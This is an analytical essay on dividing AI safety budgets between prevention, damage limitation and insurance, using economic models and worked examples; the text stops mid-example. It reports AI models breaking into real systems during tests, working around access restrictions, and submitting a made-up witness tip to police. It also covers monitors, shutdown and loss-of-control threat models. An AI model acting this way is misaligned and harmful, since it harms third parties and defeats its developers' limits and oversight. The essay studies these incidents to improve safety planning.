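# Allocating effort between preventing AI failures and limiting their damage

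## What counts as prevention, damage limitation and insurance

AI safety is the field that tries to keep AI systems from causing harm that their developers and users did not intend. The people who fund and run this work have to divide a limited budget between making failures less likely, making them less harmful, and paying for the harm afterwards. Economists have studied the same division since 1972, when Isaac Ehrlich and Gary Becker published a theory of how someone facing a possible loss should combine different kinds of protection with insurance. Little of the later work concerns AI, and applying it takes some care, mostly because AI safety measures are not already sorted into the economists' categories.

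Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, disclosed a failure of this sort in July 2026. Several of its models were in cybersecurity tests before release, and a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner left the test environment connected to the internet. The models gained unauthorised access to real systems, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026).

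Money could have helped at three points. Before the test, an engineer assigned to check the network connection would have made the break-in less likely. During the test, an alarm that halted the run once a model was inside someone else's system would have reduced the damage. Afterwards, an insurance policy or a fund could have compensated the owners of those systems.

### Probability, loss and attitudes to risk

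The simplest description of a possible failure uses two numbers, the probability p that it happens and the loss L if it does. Their product, pL, is the expected loss. A firm with a one-in-ten chance of losing $64 million therefore has an expected loss of $6.4 million. The firm will lose either nothing or $64 million, and the expected loss is the average over many firms in the same position.

Neither number means much without a stated period and activity. Suppose an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks on a computer by itself) has one chance in 10,000 of doing damage in any single run. Over 10,000 independent runs, the chance of at least one damaging run is 1 − 0.9999^10,000, or about 63%. A developer who runs a very careful agent often enough is therefore still likely to face a failure. Reducing exposure, the extent to which people build, deploy or rely on a risky system, is a separate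 way to reduce risk.

A certain bill of $6.4 million and a one-in-ten chance of a $64 million bill have the same expected loss, but most people and many firms do not consider them equally bad. Economists account for this with expected utility, which assigns a number, called utility, to every level of wealth and averages the utilities instead of the dollars. For someone who is risk-averse, each extra dollar adds less utility than the one before, so doubling a loss more than doubles the utility lost.

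For example, suppose a firm's utility is the square root of its wealth in millions of dollars. With $100 million, its utility is 10. If it lost $64 million, it would have $36 million and a utility of 6. With a one-in-ten chance of that loss, its expected utility is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 6 = 9.6, the same as having $92.16 million for certain. The firm would therefore pay up to $7.84 million to remove the risk, though the expected loss is only $6.4 million. A risk-neutral firm, which cares only about the average outcome, would pay at most $6.4 million.

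### Ehrlich and Becker's three categories

Ehrlich and Becker called spending that lowers p *self-protection* and spending that lowers L *self-insurance*. Plainer names are prevention and damage limitation. Their third category, *market insurance*, is a contract in which someone else covers a loss in return for a premium.

The actuarial scientist Wing Fung Chong has written out a version of the model for a firm that has to manage without insurance. As Chong (2026), in *Strategic Risk Reduction*, sets it up, the firm starts with wealth w, a probability p₀ of suffering a loss, and a loss of size L₀. It can lower the probability by an amount x and the loss by an amount y. Doing so costs c(x, y), which the firm pays whether or not anything goes wrong, and further reductions of either kind get steadily more expensive. There are also floors, a lowest attainable probability and a lowest attainable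 loss, both above zero. Writing p for p₀ − x and L for L₀ − y, the firm ends up with

- w − c(x, y), with probability 1 − p
- w − c(x, y) − L, with probability p

Prevention makes a failure less likely, and damage limitation makes it less harmful. With market insurance, the buyer pays a premium whether or not a failure happens and receives a payout if one does.

Insurance doesn't make the loss any smaller. If an AI agent deletes a hospital's records, the records are gone whoever pays. Insurance moves the hospital's wealth from the case where nothing happens to the case where something does. Damage limitation moves wealth in the same direction, and Ehrlich and Becker found (in Chong's summary) that insurance and damage limitation tend to replace each other, whereas insurance and prevention may either replace or reinforce each other.

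Chong illustrates prevention and damage limitation with examples from cybersecurity and floods. In cybersecurity, firewalls, access controls, phishing training and monitoring staff computers are prevention, while backups, disaster recovery, incident response and plans for keeping the business running are damage limitation. For floods, a barrier is prevention, while moving electrical equipment upstairs is damage limitation because the water still comes in.

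Economists and insurers use "self-insurance" differently. For Ehrlich and Becker, it means reducing the size of a loss. In the insurance trade, it means that a company buys no policy and pays claims out of its own reserves. A developer that sets aside $50 million for future claims is self-insured only in the trade's sense, because the reserve does not reduce the loss.

Damage limitation includes only money spent before the failure, such as the cost of training a response team, rehearsing a plan or testing a backup. Overtime pay for that team on the night of the failure is part of L.

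### Sorting AI measures

Chong's definitions extend fairly easily to AI, as long as "failure" always means an event in which an AI system causes harm that its developer or user did not intend. The table applies them to measures that developers use or discuss.

| Measure | What it does | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment training | Trains a model to pursue the aims its developers and users intend | Prevention |
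| Pre-release testing | Finds faults before the public meets them | Prevention, if the developer acts on the results |
| Staged release | Opens a system to a few users, then to more | Lower exposure, which reduces p and often L |
| Shutdown | Stops a running system | Prevention before any harm, damage limitation after |
| Backups and rollback | Restore lost data or an earlier version of a model | Damage limitation |
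| Incident response | Keeps people and plans ready for a failure | Damage limitation |
| Compensation fund | Pays those who suffered the loss | Insurance, if others share the cost by paying in beforehand |

Testing is more complicated than its row in the table suggests. A test gives the developer information, but if the developer then releases the model unchanged, the probability of failure, p, stays the same. Failures can also happen during a test. The July break-ins happened during an exercise meant to find out what the models could do before anyone outside had access to them, so a testing programme intended to reduce later risk also added to exposure.

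Whether a compensation fund counts as insurance also depends on who pays into it. If twenty developers contribute and the fund pays when one of them causes harm, it works much like insurance. If a single developer fills the fund to cover its own failures, the fund is a reserve, which the insurance trade calls "self-insurance". Victims may not care about the difference, since either payment reduces their own loss, though the total loss to everyone together stays the same.

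### Where the loss event begins

The table lists shutdown under two classes, for a reason that applies to many other measures too. Suppose an agent misbehaves in 2% of its runs, and any misbehaviour that reaches the public does $1 million of harm. A monitor catches three-quarters of the misbehaving runs and stops them before they reach the public.

Take the loss event to be harm to the public. The monitor has then reduced its probability from 2% to 0.5% per run and left the loss at $1 million, which makes it prevention. Now take the event to be the misbehaviour itself. Its probability is still 2%, with or without the monitor, but the average loss when it happens has fallen from $1 million to $250,000. The same monitor has become damage limitation. The expected loss comes to $5,000 a run both ways:

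0.005 × $1,000,000 = 0.02 × $250,000

So the label is partly a matter of bookkeeping, but it can still matter. Someone who moves the boundary halfway through a comparison can count the monitor twice, once as a lower p and once as a lower L, and arrive at a quarter of the true expected loss. The label also matters to anyone who is risk-averse. The $250,000 is an average of many runs that cost nothing and a few that cost $1 million. Treating every misbehaving run as if it cost exactly $250,000 hides the large losses, which a risk-averse person would pay extra to avoid.

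The definition of failure above sets the boundary at harm, so stopping a misbehaving agent before it hurts anyone is prevention, and stopping it once the harm has started is damage limitation. An engineer inside the company might reasonably set the boundary at the misbehaviour instead, treating the misbehaviour as the accident and everything after it as containment.

### Measures that lower both

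Some measures will not go into one class wherever the boundary lies. In 1998 the economist Lee gave these a model of their own, under the name self-insurance-cum-protection: a single activity that lowers the probability of a loss and its size together. If e is the amount of effort, expected loss becomes p(e) × L(e), and a little more effort reduces it by

−p′(e) × L(e) − p(e) × L′(e)

The primes stand for rates of change, which are both negative here, so both terms are savings. The left-hand term is the saving from making a loss less likely, and the right-hand term is the saving from making it smaller.

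Restricting an AI agent's permissions plausibly both prevents failures and limits their damage. An agent that can read a company's files but change only one folder has fewer ways to do damage, and does less damage when it goes wrong. Suppose the restriction halves p from 2% to 1% and L from $10 million to $5 million. Expected loss falls from $200,000 to $50,000, a saving of $150,000. Either halving alone would have saved $100,000, but once one has been made, the other saves only $50,000 more. Counting $100,000 under prevention and another $100,000 under damage limitation would therefore overstate the saving by $50,000.

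Chong objects that in models of this kind, the choice of effort automatically sets both p and L. In Chong's version the firm chooses them separately, and the link between them, if there is one, runs through cost. A security upgrade can create shared information and set-up costs that make prevention and recovery cheaper to install together. When the two compete for the same staff and IT budget, more of one makes the other more expensive. Both models seem useful for AI. Restricted permissions fit Lee's, since a developer can't get one effect without the other. Detailed logs of agents' actions are closer to Chong's, since a developer pays for them once and can use them to retrain the model, to prepare a faster response, or for neither.

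### Avoidance, defence and remedy

The AI governance literature has its own scheme, which sorts measures by where they break a causal chain. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) divides the chain into five stages: someone develops an AI capability; the capability spreads to users ("diffusion"); someone uses it in a way that could cause harm, or the system operates without a user; an initial harm occurs; and that harm has further impact.

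Measures aimed at AI development and diffusion are "capability-modifying". Those that act later are adaptation, which comes in three kinds. *Avoidance* makes a potentially harmful use more difficult or costly, *defence* reduces the initial harm if that use happens, and *remedy* reduces the further harm that follows. The running example is a criminal who uses AI to write fraudulent emails and get into an arms manufacturer's files. The manufacturer could hide its employees' contact details (avoidance), train staff to spot such emails and let only a few people open the sensitive files (defence), and plant misleading documents on its servers so that whatever the thief sells is worth less to the buyer (remedy).

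If the loss event is the initial harm, avoidance and defence nearly match prevention, and remedy nearly matches damage limitation. The match is inexact partly because Bernardi and colleagues define avoidance and defence by a reduction in the "expected extent" of the use or the harm, which can shrink because there are fewer events or because each is smaller. Letting only a few employees open the sensitive files makes events both fewer and smaller. In Ehrlich and Becker's terms, that measure belongs with Lee's.

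The timing of a measure also doesn't determine its category. Courts punish after the harm, but Bernardi and colleagues count a credible threat of punishment as avoidance because it discourages the harmful use. They list compensation as a remedy for cyberattacks because it spreads the costs, whereas Ehrlich and Becker would distinguish between spreading a cost and reducing it.

The boundaries are harder to draw in their example of losing control to AI. Nobody intends harm, but institutions hand decisions to AI systems because the systems seem more efficient than people, until corporate boards, governments and military commands rely on them. They define the initial harm as AI alone making high-stakes decisions on a large scale, with no human able to oversee them effectively. The impact could be worse decisions, or a population that is no longer used to making decisions. If the systems are misaligned,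 meaning that they pursue aims other than those people intended, the impact could be an existential catastrophe.

This initial harm can occur before anyone has lost anything, because it is a situation in which losses have become more likely. Bernardi and colleagues concede in a note that what counts as the initial harm in an accident is open to stipulation, and here that choice determines whether a remedy counts as prevention or damage limitation. One of their remedies is for government agencies to remove harmful AI decision-makers from critical roles, much as antitrust agencies act against companies. Removal is damage limitation if the initial harm is the disappearance of oversight, but it is prevention, and perhaps the last chance of it, if the initial harm is the catastrophe that could follow.

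Alignment work is even harder to classify. Bernardi and colleagues list training methods that produce safer outputs as a way of modifying capabilities, which is at the start of the chain. In their loss-of-control example, however, they count efforts to make AI systems act as people wish "even where humans are incapable of providing effective supervision" as defence. By their definition, defence should reduce the initial harm, which here is the absence of oversight. A well-aligned system that decides alone doesn't restore oversight, but it does make the results less bad. That seems more like remedy, or like a development measure placed too late in the chain. Some of this research may restore a degree of oversight, in which case defence is the right category. Classification is simpler under Ehrlich and Becker's scheme if the harm is treated as the loss event, because alignment work is then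 prevention except where it only makes the harm smaller.

Two of their other proposals are harder to classify when there is more than one failure to consider. Shared incident reporting is a remedy in the loss-of-control example because it helps institutions piece together scattered failures, but the same report is prevention for the next failure. Staged release is a diffusion measure, but they also recommend it because it gives society more time to adapt, so part of its value comes from the defences and remedies that other people build in the meantime. The chain shows who might act and when more clearly than Ehrlich and Becker's scheme does, but it is worse at separating p from L, and budgeting requires that separation.

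### The false tip in Philadelphia

Anthropic published a second set of incidents on 9 October 2026 that are hard to sort under either scheme. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, 2026) groups them into four categories. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, worked around restrictions to reach data behind a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get past limits in one of its own tools. Some of the sites belonged to federal, state and local government agencies.

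The case that drew most attention began on 18 July, when Claude Haiku 4.5 was "generating and performing example tasks on randomly selected webpages". One of the pages concerned an unsolved homicide in Philadelphia and had a police form for tips. The model wrote that it might have information and that it recalled seeing "someone matching the description" near the street named on the page, although the website contained no description. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic had barred the model from logging in, opening accounts, giving out personal data, buying things or sending anything destructive, but that its instructions "did not rule out form submissions".

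Those instructions were Anthropic's preventive measure, but they left the model to judge what counted as destructive, which a made-up witness statement in a murder case arguably is. They failed to prevent the tip, and a spam filter kept it from doing more harm. Fortune reported in *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) that after Anthropic got in touch, the police found the submission in the website's records, marked as spam and never forwarded to them. The filter limited the damage if the loss event is a false statement entering a police system, but it prevented the loss event if that is a detective spending a week on an invented witness, or a family hearing that there is a new lead.

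In Ehrlich and Becker's model, one party faces the loss and pays for the protection. Here Anthropic created the risk, and the filter belonged to the police department's website, presumably to block ordinary junk. Its success probably shouldn't be credited to anyone's spending on AI safety. The false tip it caught had no name or telephone number, so this one case is also weak evidence of how the filter would treat another tip that might include them.

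Detection was poor. According to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026), Anthropic found the tip in its own test logs on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it. The company told the police nine days later, on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026). The police called the delay "unacceptable". The delay did little harm because the filter had worked. Had the filter let the tip through, investigators could have had a false witness on file for more than eleven weeks before anyone warned them. The logs were a form of damage limitation that Anthropic already had in place, but they lost most of their value while nobody found the entry.

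*Anthropic says Claude sent a fake murder tip to police* (Stan, 2026), drawing on New York Times reporting, says that Claude agents also filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a State Department form and that the department processed none of them. Anthropic judges that the cases it has identified to date had "minimal real-world impact". That seems fair for those cases, but it is the company's own judgement, and a search that took 72 days to find a false murder tip may well have missed other incidents.

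In response, Anthropic briefed the White House and notified each agency involved, which counts as damage limitation, though it came late. It also said it was changing its training to make further misbehaviour less likely, which is prevention. Most of the incidents were what it calls "persistence", where Claude cannot complete a task as given and works around a restriction instead of stopping. The Philadelphia tip does not obviously fit that description, since no restriction stood in the way, so training against persistence might not have prevented it.

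The largest immediate step, turning off live internet access for all internal evaluations, reduces exposure, which is neither prevention nor damage limitation in the usual sense. An agent without a connection cannot send anything to anyone, however badly it behaves, but the company also learns less about how its models act on the real web. Anthropic intends to keep access off until it has confirmed that its monitoring will "reliably catch behaviors like these". Whether that monitoring prevents harm or only limits it depends on when it catches the behavior. A monitor that checked the logs every morning would have cut the delay from 72 days to one, but the tip would still have gone out. To prevent the tip, the monitor would have had to intervene before the model pressed "submit".

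## Dividing a budget to minimise expected loss

Suppose a developer has no insurance and cares only about the average outcome. It spends x on prevention and y on damage limitation, both in millions of dollars. The probability of failure, p(x), falls as x rises, and the loss from a failure, L(y), falls as y rises. The developer wants to make this total as small as possible:

x + y + p(x)L(y)

The first two terms are money the developer is certain to spend, and the third is the expected loss that remains. Minimising the total isn't the same as minimising risk, because a developer that spends $50 million to remove $20 million of expected loss is $30 million worse off on average. The calculation therefore determines both how much to spend and how to divide it. If a board has already fixed the budget, only the division is left to decide.

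### The two marginal conditions

Another $1 million of prevention lowers the probability of failure by about −p′(x), where the prime again stands for a rate of change. Each failure avoided saves L(y), so the expected saving is −p′(x)L(y), in millions. The purchase is worth making if that comes to more than 1. By the same reasoning, another $1 million of damage limitation saves −p(x)L′(y). If the best plan includes some of each, it satisfies

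- −p′(x) × L(y) = 1
- −p(x) × L′(y) = 1

In words, the last million spent on prevention and the last million spent on damage limitation each reduce expected loss by exactly a million. If either reduced it by more, the developer should spend more on it.

The return to prevention rises with L, the loss from a failure, so a company whose agents make payments has more reason to prevent failures than one whose agents draft newsletters. The return to damage limitation rises with p, the probability of a failure, so backups are worth more to a company whose agents often delete files by mistake. Because prevention lowers p and damage limitation lowers L, each reduces the return to the other.

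On 1 August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed software with a configuration error that reactivated old code, and it lost $440 million in 45 minutes before its staff stopped the system. Srivastava and Sah (2026) analyse the case in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* by splitting expected loss into three factors: the probability that a system malfunctions, the probability that a malfunction turns into harm, and the average severity of the harm. For Knight they use 0.98, 0.9 and $500 million, which multiply to about $441 million. Better oversight, including a switch to halt trading within five minutes, would have cut the probability of a malfunction turning into harm from 0.9 to 0.15 and the expected loss to about $74 million, while better testing would have cut the probability of a malfunction from 0.98 to 0.1 and the expected loss to $45 million.

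They do not calculate the expected loss with both good testing and oversight, but it is 0.1 × 0.15 × $500 million, or $7.5 million. Oversight therefore saves about $367 million on its own, but only $37.5 million, about a tenth as much, when added to good testing. That is still well above the $1–5 million a year that they suggest oversight might cost.

The 0.98 figure is somewhat doubtful because Srivastava and Sah treat the loss Knight actually suffered as the expected loss. A firm with a one-in-ten chance of the same accident would also have lost $440 million if the accident happened, so a single disaster provides very little evidence about p.

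For a fixed budget, they reach the same kind of condition as the one above. The money should be divided between validating the model and overseeing it so that an extra dollar spent on either saves the same expected loss. They then argue that highly automated systems, where a malfunction nearly always turns into harm, call for moving money from validation to oversight. That doesn't follow from the condition. Only the return to validation includes the probability that a malfunction turns into harm, so a high probability is, if anything, a reason to validate more. Their conclusion also requires that firms have neglected oversight so badly that the first improvements to it are still cheap. This may well be true of many firms, but it depends on costs that they leave to later work to measure. In their own figures for Knight, testing does better than oversight.

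### Why the best plan may be all of one

Both marginal conditions hold as equalities only when the developer buys some prevention and some damage limitation. If, at the best level of prevention, the first million spent on damage limitation would reduce expected loss by less than a million, the developer should buy no damage limitation. The same rule applies to prevention.

Plans of this sort are more likely here than in ordinary budgeting, because the two kinds of protection undercut each other. A developer that shifts money into prevention lowers p, which makes damage limitation less attractive. Cutting damage limitation raises L, which makes prevention more attractive, and so on towards the extreme. Diminishing returns pull the other way, since each further reduction in p or L usually costs more than the last. For a mixture to be the cheapest plan, diminishing returns have to be strong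 enough:

p″(x)L(y) × p(x)L″(y) ≥ [p′(x)L′(y)]²

The terms with double primes measure how quickly returns diminish, and the right-hand side measures how much each kind of protection reduces the benefit of the other. A plan can satisfy both marginal conditions but fail this one, and be worse than plans that shift slightly more of the budget to either prevention or damage limitation.

In an example Chong constructs, a firm starts with a 30% chance of losing 1 unit. It judges risk by the average over the worst half of outcomes, which is twice the ordinary expected loss when the chance of failure is below 50%. Two plans tie for best. One lowers the probability to 18% and the loss to 0.98, and the other lowers them to 28% and 0.83. The plan halfway between them, with a 23% chance of losing 0.905, satisfies both marginal conditions but is worse than either. The difference in cost is under 0.03%,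 too small to notice in practice, but a committee that checked only the marginal conditions could choose the wrong plan.

*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) models a defender of a financial system who divides a fixed budget between detecting attacks and preventing them. The best plan includes both only when the attacker's capability is below a threshold. Above it, the whole budget goes to prevention. Detection isn't quite the same as damage limitation, and the reason for putting everything into one option is also different here, because detection can itself add to the tail of very large losses. The more it adds, the lower the threshold at which the defender should stop paying for detection.

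### A worked example

The following numbers are illustrative, not estimates for any real developer. Amounts are in millions of dollars. Without protection, a system has a 10% chance of causing a loss of 1,000, and spending reduces both numbers exponentially:

- p(x) = 0.10e^(−x/20)
- L(y) = 1,000e^(−y/40)

On these curves, every $13.9 million of prevention halves the probability, and every $27.7 million of damage limitation halves the loss. Either halving reduces the expected loss by the same amount, so the developer should spend only on prevention, which is cheaper. If it spends x million dollars, its spending plus the expected loss comes to x + 100e^(−x/20) million dollars. This total is lowest when 5e^(−x/20) = 1, which gives x = 20 ln 5, or about 32.2. At that point the probability is 2%, the expected loss is $20 million, and the total is $52.2 million. Adding $1 million of damage limitation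 would then reduce the expected loss by only about $0.5 million. The best plan using damage limitation alone would cost $76.7 million in total.

On these curves, no loss is large enough to justify spending anything on damage limitation. If the loss is $10,000 million instead of $1,000 million, the developer spends $78.2 million on prevention and brings the probability down to 0.2%. The remaining expected loss is again $20 million, and the first $1 million spent on damage limitation would still reduce it by only $0.5 million.

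That result assumes that enough spending can push the probability of failure as close to zero as desired. In practice, prevention may stop lowering the probability before then. For example, testers cannot try every situation a system will meet, and some faults come from instructions that nobody recognised as ambiguous. Ceci and Cretarola (2025) make the general point in *Self-Protection and Self-Insurance for General Risk Models via a BSDE Approach* that some risks, such as major earthquakes, cyber-attacks and pandemics, cannot be avoided entirely.

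So suppose instead that no amount of prevention gets the probability below 2%, and no amount of damage limitation gets the loss below a fifth of its original size, L₀:

- p(x) = 0.02 + 0.08e^(−x/20)
- L(y) = L₀(0.2 + 0.8e^(−y/40))

As before, the probability starts at 10% and the loss at L₀. The table gives the best plan for four values of L₀, with rounded figures.

| Loss without protection | Prevention | Damage limitation | Remaining expected loss | Total cost | Total with prevention alone |
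|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 27.7 | 0 | 40.0 | 67.7 | 67.7 |
| 1,500 | 35.8 | 0 | 50.0 | 85.8 | 85.8 |
| 5,000 | 45.4 | 41.6 | 68.3 | 155.2 | 179.9 |
| 10,000 | 53.1 | 65.4 | 91.2 | 209.7 | 293.8 |

At stakes of $1,000 million, the developer still spends nothing on damage limitation. At $10,000 million, it spends more on damage limitation than on prevention, and using prevention alone would cost it about $84 million more in total. With prevention alone, it would spend $73.8 million and reduce the probability of failure to 2.2%, close to the floor. Another $1 million of prevention would then save only $1 million, while the first $1 million of damage limitation would save $4.4 million. Under the best plan, the developer spends almost twice as much on prevention as it does at $1,000 million, but further reductions in probability become expensive while the potential loss is still large.

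Damage limitation first becomes worth buying at a loss of $1,500 million, and that threshold depends heavily on the floor. For a probability floor f, with the other numbers unchanged, the threshold is $30 million divided by f. If the floor is 1% instead of 2%, the threshold doubles to $3,000 million. If there is no floor, the threshold is infinite, as in the exponential case. Two people who agree about everything else could therefore reach opposite conclusions about damage limitation if one thinks alignment research can make failures almost impossible and the other thinks it can't reduce their probability below 2%. The floor is hard to estimate in advance because it becomes visible only after somebody has spent enough to get near it.

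The total cost matters as well as how the budget is divided. At the highest stakes in the table, a developer that protects itself as well as it can still faces an average cost of $210 million from running the system. If the system will earn less than that, the developer should reduce its exposure or not deploy at all, options that x and y don't cover.

### Shared and competing costs

The example has separate prices for the two kinds of protection, although some work, such as keeping logs, serves both. In the table's first row, the first $1 million spent on damage limitation would have saved $0.8 million. If shared work cut the cost of that protection to $0.7 million, the developer should buy some.

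Competition for the same staff has the opposite effect but may not change the plan. In the last row, prevention alone would become the best choice only if the price of damage limitation more than quadrupled.

Chong gives an exact condition for when shared costs turn prevention and damage limitation from substitutes into complements, so that buying more of one is a reason to buy more of the other. For plain expected loss, if prevention lowers the probability of failure by one percentage point, cutting the loss from a failure by $1 million becomes worth $10,000 less. The two are complements only if shared costs make that cut more than $10,000 cheaper. A smaller saving from common tools or shared staff makes a mixture more attractive, but the two remain substitutes.

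### When to spend

A single choice of x and y also leaves out timing. In Ceci and Cretarola's model, losses keep arriving at random. One effort scales down how often they arrive, another scales down how large each is, and the person paying can adjust both as the danger changes. Minimising the average loss still means minimising a product, with the expected number of failures a year in place of p. But a plan based on the average over ten years could be wrong for most of those years.

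Even within prevention, timing can matter a good deal. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) models how much of its computing power a developer should give to safety research while its systems improve. If the share has to stay constant, the most the developer's budget allows is 14.77%, which lowers the probability of catastrophe in the model from 75% to 57.68%. Another schedule starts with more than a third of the computing power in safety and then lowers the share in stages. At the paper's baseline budget, front-loading of this kind, with the computing power taken from serving customers, achieves nearly all the gains of the more complicated plans the paper tests. Early on, the developer gives up little by doing safety work, because it has little computing power to divert and its models are not yet very valuable to customers, yet the work protects against almost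 all of the later danger. The percentages depend on the model's assumptions, including a starting risk of 75% that many people would reject, but the reason for doing safety work early seems less sensitive to that number.

Damage limitation may not follow the same schedule. A response plan written for today's systems could be useless for the systems in use five years from now, but a hospital that learns to work without its computers will still benefit from that, whichever model fails.

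### Three layers and the halving rule

Nobody has good estimates of p(x) and L(y) for the worst risks, so a rule that needs less information would be useful. Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg (2020), in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, offer one. They divide the path to extinction into three steps, each with a layer of defence. Prevention stops a catastrophe from happening, response stops a catastrophe from becoming global, and resilience stops a global catastrophe from killing everyone or preventing recovery. The probability of extinction from a given risk is then

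p = c × g × e

where c is the probability that the risk gets past prevention and causes a catastrophe, g is the probability that it then gets past response, and e is the probability that it then gets past resilience. If the loss event is the catastrophe, c belongs to prevention and the other two to damage limitation. If the loss event is extinction, all three lower its probability.

Suppose c is 0.2, g is 0.5 and e is 0.1, so that p is 1%. Lowering c by 0.05 reduces p to 0.75%, lowering g by 0.05 reduces it to 0.9%, and lowering e by 0.05 reduces it to 0.5%. Equal reductions in percentage points therefore have unequal effects, but halving any of the three factors always halves p. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues conclude that a funder should ask which factor it can halve the most times with the money available.

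A factor close to 1 is usually a poor target for spending, because getting from 100% to 50% may be much harder than getting from 10% to 5%. A large asteroid is an example. Astronomers might find and deflect it, and governments might store food, but once it hits, the catastrophe is hardly ever local. Since g, the chance that the catastrophe becomes global, is close to 1 and nearly impossible to reduce, the money should go to deflection and food.

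One of their other scenarios is an AI agent that learns unexpectedly fast and kills people to stop them interfering with its objectives. They expect such a catastrophe to grow in a few large steps, which leaves few chances to respond, though blocking even one step would achieve a lot. In the last stage, the agent would try to reach everyone and could anticipate the survivors' plans. If that description is right, g and e might both be close to 1, and the rule would favour prevention even more strongly than it does for asteroids. Someone who expects AI systems to cause trouble gradually, with many visible steps, would set g much lower and find response more attractive.

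Cotton-Barratt and colleagues argue that if each layer has a decent chance of stopping the risk, the cheapest improvements in any one layer soon run out, and it becomes cheaper to halve the risk again by improving another. A large enough budget should therefore fund all three layers. A small one may run out before the second layer becomes competitive, and they accept that spreading the money is best only for a funder that can spend a relatively large amount in total.

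The argument assumes no particular curves, so the worked example can test it. In the version without floors, the rule gives exactly the right answer, since halving p always costs $13.9 million and halving L always costs $27.7 million. But the case for funding every layer fails, because prevention stays cheaper however large the budget becomes. Prevention does have diminishing returns in the ordinary sense, since each extra million removes less probability than the one before, but the argument needs the stronger condition that each successive *halving* costs more than the last. That condition holds near a floor, and probably in much real safety work.

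With floors, the example supports them. Dividing one marginal condition by the other gives

p′(x)/p(x) = L′(y)/L(y)

so a developer should buy whichever protection gives the larger percentage reduction per million, until the two are equal. At the start, $1 million of prevention cuts p by 4%, while $1 million of damage limitation cuts L by 2%. Prevention's percentage falls to 2% once spending on it reaches $35.8 million, and from then on the developer should fund both.

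The loss, L₀, cancels out of this condition, so higher stakes justify spending on damage limitation only because they justify a larger budget. A developer with $1,000 million at stake stops spending at $27.7 million, before damage limitation becomes competitive, whereas one with $10,000 million at stake spends $118.5 million. This closely matches what Cotton-Barratt and colleagues conclude about small and large budgets.

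The rule is less reliable if someone applies it literally, in whole halvings. The first halving of p, from 10% to 5%, costs $19.6 million. The second, from 5% to 2.5%, costs about $36 million, and the first halving of L costs about $39 million. The rule would therefore put a budget of $55.5 million entirely into prevention, which leaves an expected loss of $250 million at the highest stakes in the table. Spending about $39 million on prevention and the rest on damage limitation leaves $229 million. The second halving of p is cheap on average, but its last part is expensive because p is near the floor. Comparing the cost of small percentage reductions, such as the next 5%, avoids the mistake.

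How much a layer already receives is a weak guide to how much it should receive. A funder would need to know how much the next dollar spent on it would reduce expected loss. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that known investment in resilience remains limited relative to the potential scale of the risks from general-purpose AI. There may be cheap ways to halve the damage that nobody has found yet, as there often are in areas few people have studied. But in the table's first row, the right amount to spend on damage limitation is zero, so a small budget alone doesn't show that anyone has made a mistake.

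Cotton-Barratt and colleagues also acknowledge that they don't consider how to divide money between different risks, and that they assume work on one layer has no effect on the others. That is a strong assumption for AI systems that might defeat several defences at once.

### Counting the smaller disasters

A more basic objection is that the probability of extinction is the wrong thing to minimise, because smaller disasters also matter and are much more frequent. Prevention stops catastrophes that would have stayed local as well as those that would have spread, whereas resilience in this model helps only in the rare cases where the other two layers have failed. A rule that values halving e and halving c equally ignores all the harm short of extinction.

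To include that harm, let A be the loss from any catastrophe, B the extra loss if it becomes global, and C the extra loss if everyone dies. The expected loss is

c × (A + gB + geC)

Halving c halves the whole expression, while halving g doesn't change the A term and halving e doesn't change the A or B terms. With the earlier probabilities, and losses of 10, 100 and 1,000 units for A, B and C, the expected loss is 22 units. Halving c reduces it to 11, halving g to 12, and halving e only to 17. If each halving costs the same, prevention is the best use of the budget and resilience is clearly the worst.

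How much this matters depends on C. If extinction is worse by a million units instead of a thousand, the expected loss is about 10,012 units, and halving any of the three factors reduces it to between 5,006 and 5,012. The smaller disasters then add little to the expected loss, so the original rule is nearly exact. This case roughly fits people who give great weight to the loss of all future generations, but it may not fit those who mainly count the deaths of people now alive.

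The objection doesn't affect Cotton-Barratt and colleagues' arithmetic, because they aimed only to reduce the risk of extinction. But a government also has to care about disasters that most people survive, so it should put more into prevention, and somewhat more into response, than it would if extinction were its only concern.

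## How aversion to risk changes the division

The developer in the previous section cared only about its average cost. A risk-averse developer would spend more on limiting damage but might not spend more on preventing failures, as Dionne and Eeckhoudt (1984) showed in *Self-Insurance, Self-Protection and Increased Risk Aversion*. Economists still disagree about when this result applies. Peter (2024) surveys the later work in *The economics of self-protection*.

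### Two offers at the same price

Suppose a developer has $100 million and a 10% chance of losing $90 million. It can buy one of two measures, each for $5 million. The preventive measure halves the probability to 5%. The damage-limiting measure leaves the probability alone and cuts the loss to $50 million. In millions, the developer ends up with

- no protection: 100, or 10 if the failure happens (10% chance)
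- prevention: 95, or 5 if the failure happens (5% chance)
- damage limitation: 95, or 45 if the failure happens (10% chance)

A risk-neutral developer refuses both offers because each costs $5 million, while prevention reduces expected loss by only $4.5 million and damage limitation by only $4 million. Its average wealth is $91 million without protection, $90.5 million with prevention and $90 million with damage limitation.

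Now suppose the developer is risk-averse and its utility is the natural logarithm of its wealth. Its expected utilities are

- no protection: 0.9 ln 100 + 0.1 ln 10 = 4.375
- prevention: 0.95 ln 95 + 0.05 ln 5 = 4.407
- damage limitation: 0.9 ln 95 + 0.1 ln 45 = 4.479

This developer would accept either offer, though it likes damage limitation better.

A third developer is more cautious still. Economists measure caution of this kind by *relative risk aversion*, which describes how fast the value of an extra dollar falls as wealth grows. Logarithmic utility has a relative risk aversion of 1, and a dollar is then worth ten times as much to a firm with $10 million as to one with $100 million. With a relative risk aversion of 3, it is worth a thousand times as much. Utility in that case is −1/(2w²), where w is wealth, so the developer wants the average of 1/w² to be as low as possible:

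- no protection: 0.9/100² + 0.1/10² = 0.00109
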